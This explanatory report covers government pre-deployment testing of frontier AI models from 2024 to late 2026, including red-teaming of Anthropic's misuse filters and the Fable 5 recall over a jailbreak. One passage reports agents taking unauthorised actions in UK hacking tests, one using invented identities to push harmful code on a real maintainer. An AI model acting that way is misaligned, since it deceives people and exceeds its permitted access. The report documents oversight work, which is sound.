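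This time the report had no section on safeguards. The institutes gave no reason, but the version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so testing its safeguards would have been of limited use. That version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their agents and reran the full tests, but warned that a better-optimised o1 might score higher. UK AISI added that it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's hacking ability in the time it had.

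US AISI brought in more experts from other parts of the government. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institute also rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions on DNA and protein sequences so that models had to produce their own answers. Most models did worse, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated their scores, perhaps including the October model's score in its best subject.

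Overall, o1 performed about as well as the models already on sale. Its clearest lead was on Cybench, where it solved 45% of the challenges in ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved everything the other models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges. On the British hacking tasks, it scored 79% at the non-expert level, and the October model scored 90%. At the apprentice level, the results section gives o1 36% and the October model 46%, although the institutes' opening summary gives both models 46%. On MLAgentBench, o1 scored 48% and the best comparison model 49%. It solved 50% of UK AISI's software engineering tasks, and the October model solved 67%.

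The second report also showed how much such scores depend on the test set-up. The October model scored 36% on the apprentice hacking tasks in November and 46% in December. On MLAgentBench, its score fell from 57% to 49% and the June model's fell from 46% to 30%, even though US AISI had given the agents more steps. The December averages leave out one of the nine tasks, but that explains little of the drop. Anthropic had already released both models, so the more likely causes of the differences are changes to the agents and the tests, along with chance. A government that wanted to tie rules to a fixed score would first have had to keep the test the same.

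Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not publish the government findings itself. Its *o1 System Card* (2024), the equivalent of a model card, says that the two institutes tested a version of o1 before release and that their evaluations were "not included in this report".

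## Government testing from 2025 to December 2026

The two institutes that produced the joint reports of late 2024 had both been renamed by the summer of 2025. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks to security, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

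In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted CAISI to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, a role in tension with testing those companies' products.

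Neither change ended pre-deployment testing. Both governments kept the work on weapons and hacking, which had been central to the 2024 tests, and testers soon got much deeper access.

### Tests of Anthropic's misuse filters

In September 2025 Anthropic described a year of work with both bodies. It had asked them to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, automated filters that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions of the filters before the company released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 that year. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received:

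- prototypes of the filters before they went live
- models with full protection, partial protection and none, including helpful-only versions
- internal documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact requests they should block
- the scores that the filters gave to conversations, as the testers worked

The June 2024 addendum mentioned only one near-final version of one model and did not explain what UK AISI could do with it. With the range of versions they received later, testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They could also use the helpful-only versions to measure the model's abilities, which neither institute had reported doing with the October 2024 model.

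Anthropic said that the testers found weaknesses before and after the launches, and that it fixed them. In one case, the company said, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a patch would have dealt with only a single attack.

This is Anthropic's own account. The company gave no figures for the number or severity of the weaknesses testers found, and it did not mention postponing a release. This kind of testing suits voluntary cooperation unusually well, because a company benefits from learning of a weakness in its filters that it can usually fix before launch. A finding that the model itself is too dangerous would be much less welcome, and the 2025 account offers little evidence of how a developer would respond to one.

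### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on government access to unreleased models on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days.

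The scheme begins with classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

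The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may come well before a public launch. They are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14.

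Trump's stated policy was to improve security without "overly burdensome regulation". The order accordingly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. It also does not specify what should happen if a test goes badly.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, a White House official said. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it covers only hacking. The joint tests of 2024 also covered biology and software development. The order does not prevent CAISI from testing those areas under its own agreements.

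The public has not seen the framework. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had yet to release it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

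Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, because publishing them could show adversaries what the NSA knows and let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. Those reasons don't apply to the scheme's rules, such as which agency receives the model, what a developer agrees to and who sees the results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more to the concentration of power than to the classification. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access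 to a leading model is valuable and no company can currently tell whether it qualifies. An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce before a launch, but the plan would leave the final decision with the government and would not require publishing the tests.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

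The government had tested Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a narrower way around the safeguards, prompted the directive.

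Anthropic argued that this was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. But the Center for AI Safety pointed out in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 might be a national security risk too.

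The dispute is over how much an attacker would have gained. If Anthropic's comparison is right, they would have gained very little, because the same help was already available from other models. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had only the company's side of the technical argument. The Center for AI Safety's point would be stronger if someone had found a universal jailbreak, but nobody had by the end of June.

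Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. He wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

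The word "approve" is striking because the government has no licensing scheme. It does not technically contradict the June order, because the disclaimer of licensing power there covers only its own section, and export controls rest on separate authority. In practice, though, Anthropic could not sell its best model for 18 days, until the government was satisfied.

The terms of the settlement also make the company's cooperation less voluntary than it looks. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security and to the accompanying safeguards, along with staff and computing power to support the tests. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report, Lutnick's letter tied the lifting of the controls to cooperation on future models. In it, he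 warned that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

OpenAI had a similar experience that month, though the government made a request rather than issuing a formal order. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The institutes had stressed in 2024 that they had no say over launches, but by the summer of 2026 the US government could delay one. It had not published a standard for when it would do so.

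### The limits on CAISI

CAISI had little of this power. The June order gives the security agencies the central role in testing and lists the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, among those to be consulted. The Center for AI Safety cited reports that some officials had pushed for this arrangement because they wanted traditional security agencies in charge of the national security side of AI.

Within days, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). That instruction would have ruled out the joint reports of 2024. In August, members of Congress began asking why such reports had stopped.

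The centre was also short of leaders and money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

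By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. That month the White House planned to take over supervision of three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report from The Information.

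In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding.

The official reason is plausible, since several agencies now share the testing, Commerce had a minor part in the June order, and a small centre without a permanent head could easily be left out of decisions. But the critics' worry is hard to dismiss while the centre publishes nothing. If CAISI still released its scores and methods, outsiders could notice a softened conclusion, whoever its staff reported to. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but under the present arrangement there probably wouldn't be any even if someone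 had.

### The order of access

In September 2026, news outlets reported that the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American testers had seen them. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary, described the original request more broadly, as a request not to share new models with UK AISI before release.

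The two versions may differ little in practice. Testers usually get a model only shortly before its launch, so if the Americans used all of that time, British testing afterwards would come too late to affect the release.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 10 September that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test at least one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. The decision caused concern in the British government, though publicly the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations at the time doesn't explain the decision, because it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it.

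Washington's request is one likely explanation. Another is an incident that summer, when UK AISI tested Anthropic models for hacking ability with internet access and with the company's cyber safeguards turned off. Ticong reported that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of its 122 runs, all but two involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent used invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic admitted failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber tests. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

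In June 2024 the order had been the reverse, with UK AISI testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and passing its results to an American institute that had no access agreement of its own. The US government's request would have made the UK wait for the Americans or miss the pre-release period altogether. Meta had made the related argument in April 2024 that an American company should answer to American regulators.

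The administration has not made its reasons public, and its representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters. It may have wanted to learn what a model could do before any foreign government did, an understandable aim if the model is good at hacking. But keeping a model from UK AISI would deprive both governments of important information, since the Americans could expect to share in British findings under the 2024 memorandum. UK AISI has eight times CAISI's budget, and its tests of Mythos 5 found behaviour that a government would want to know about.

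The reversal let the companies share models with Britain again but did not require them to. It also left UK AISI's access dependent on the goodwill of both the developers and a second government.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic now publishes system cards instead of model cards, and they cover more than one version of a model. Its June 2026 card describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model, Fable with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and Mythos without them. In September Anthropic did the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A bare statement that a government "tested the model", like the one in June 2024, would therefore be less informative now. Testing Mythos mainly measures what the model can do, while testing Fable also shows whether the safeguards hold.

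Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 gives more detail than the two sentences of June 2024. It says that the tests targeted the safeguards in the weeks before launch and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the thousands of hours of testing are a combined total for two governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff, so the British and American shares are unknown. Neither government has published separate findings, and CAISI has not been free to do so since June.

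Private evaluators now have closer access, in some respects, than the governments had described. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR can therefore publish criticism that CAISSI would have to keep private under its current instructions.

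### Moves towards compulsory testing

No American law yet requires a developer to give the government a model before release. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the Associated Press found that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. On 9 October his AI task force went further and announced that developers must report security incidents, but that duty begins only after an incident has occurred.

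State laws go further on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

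Illinois has gone furthest. Its law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could miss a model that a company trains and launches between audits. None of these provisions requires a developer to give a government an unreleased model or wait for its decision before release.

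U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers. The Center for AI Safety noted that the bill would also override local laws on AI development, so its net effect would depend on how strict the federal audits were.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He wants compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators inside the labs, and the government to have the power to block risky training. He also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

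David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point, since large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than new rivals. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer a predictable process, having lost its best model for 18 days because of a letter that gave no details. But Anthropic had asked for a transparent statutory process on the day the letter arrived, and the plan would give the government power over its training runs as well as its competitors'.

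Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), presents the compact as an aim for negotiation. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). UK AISI therefore still has no legal right to see a model before release.
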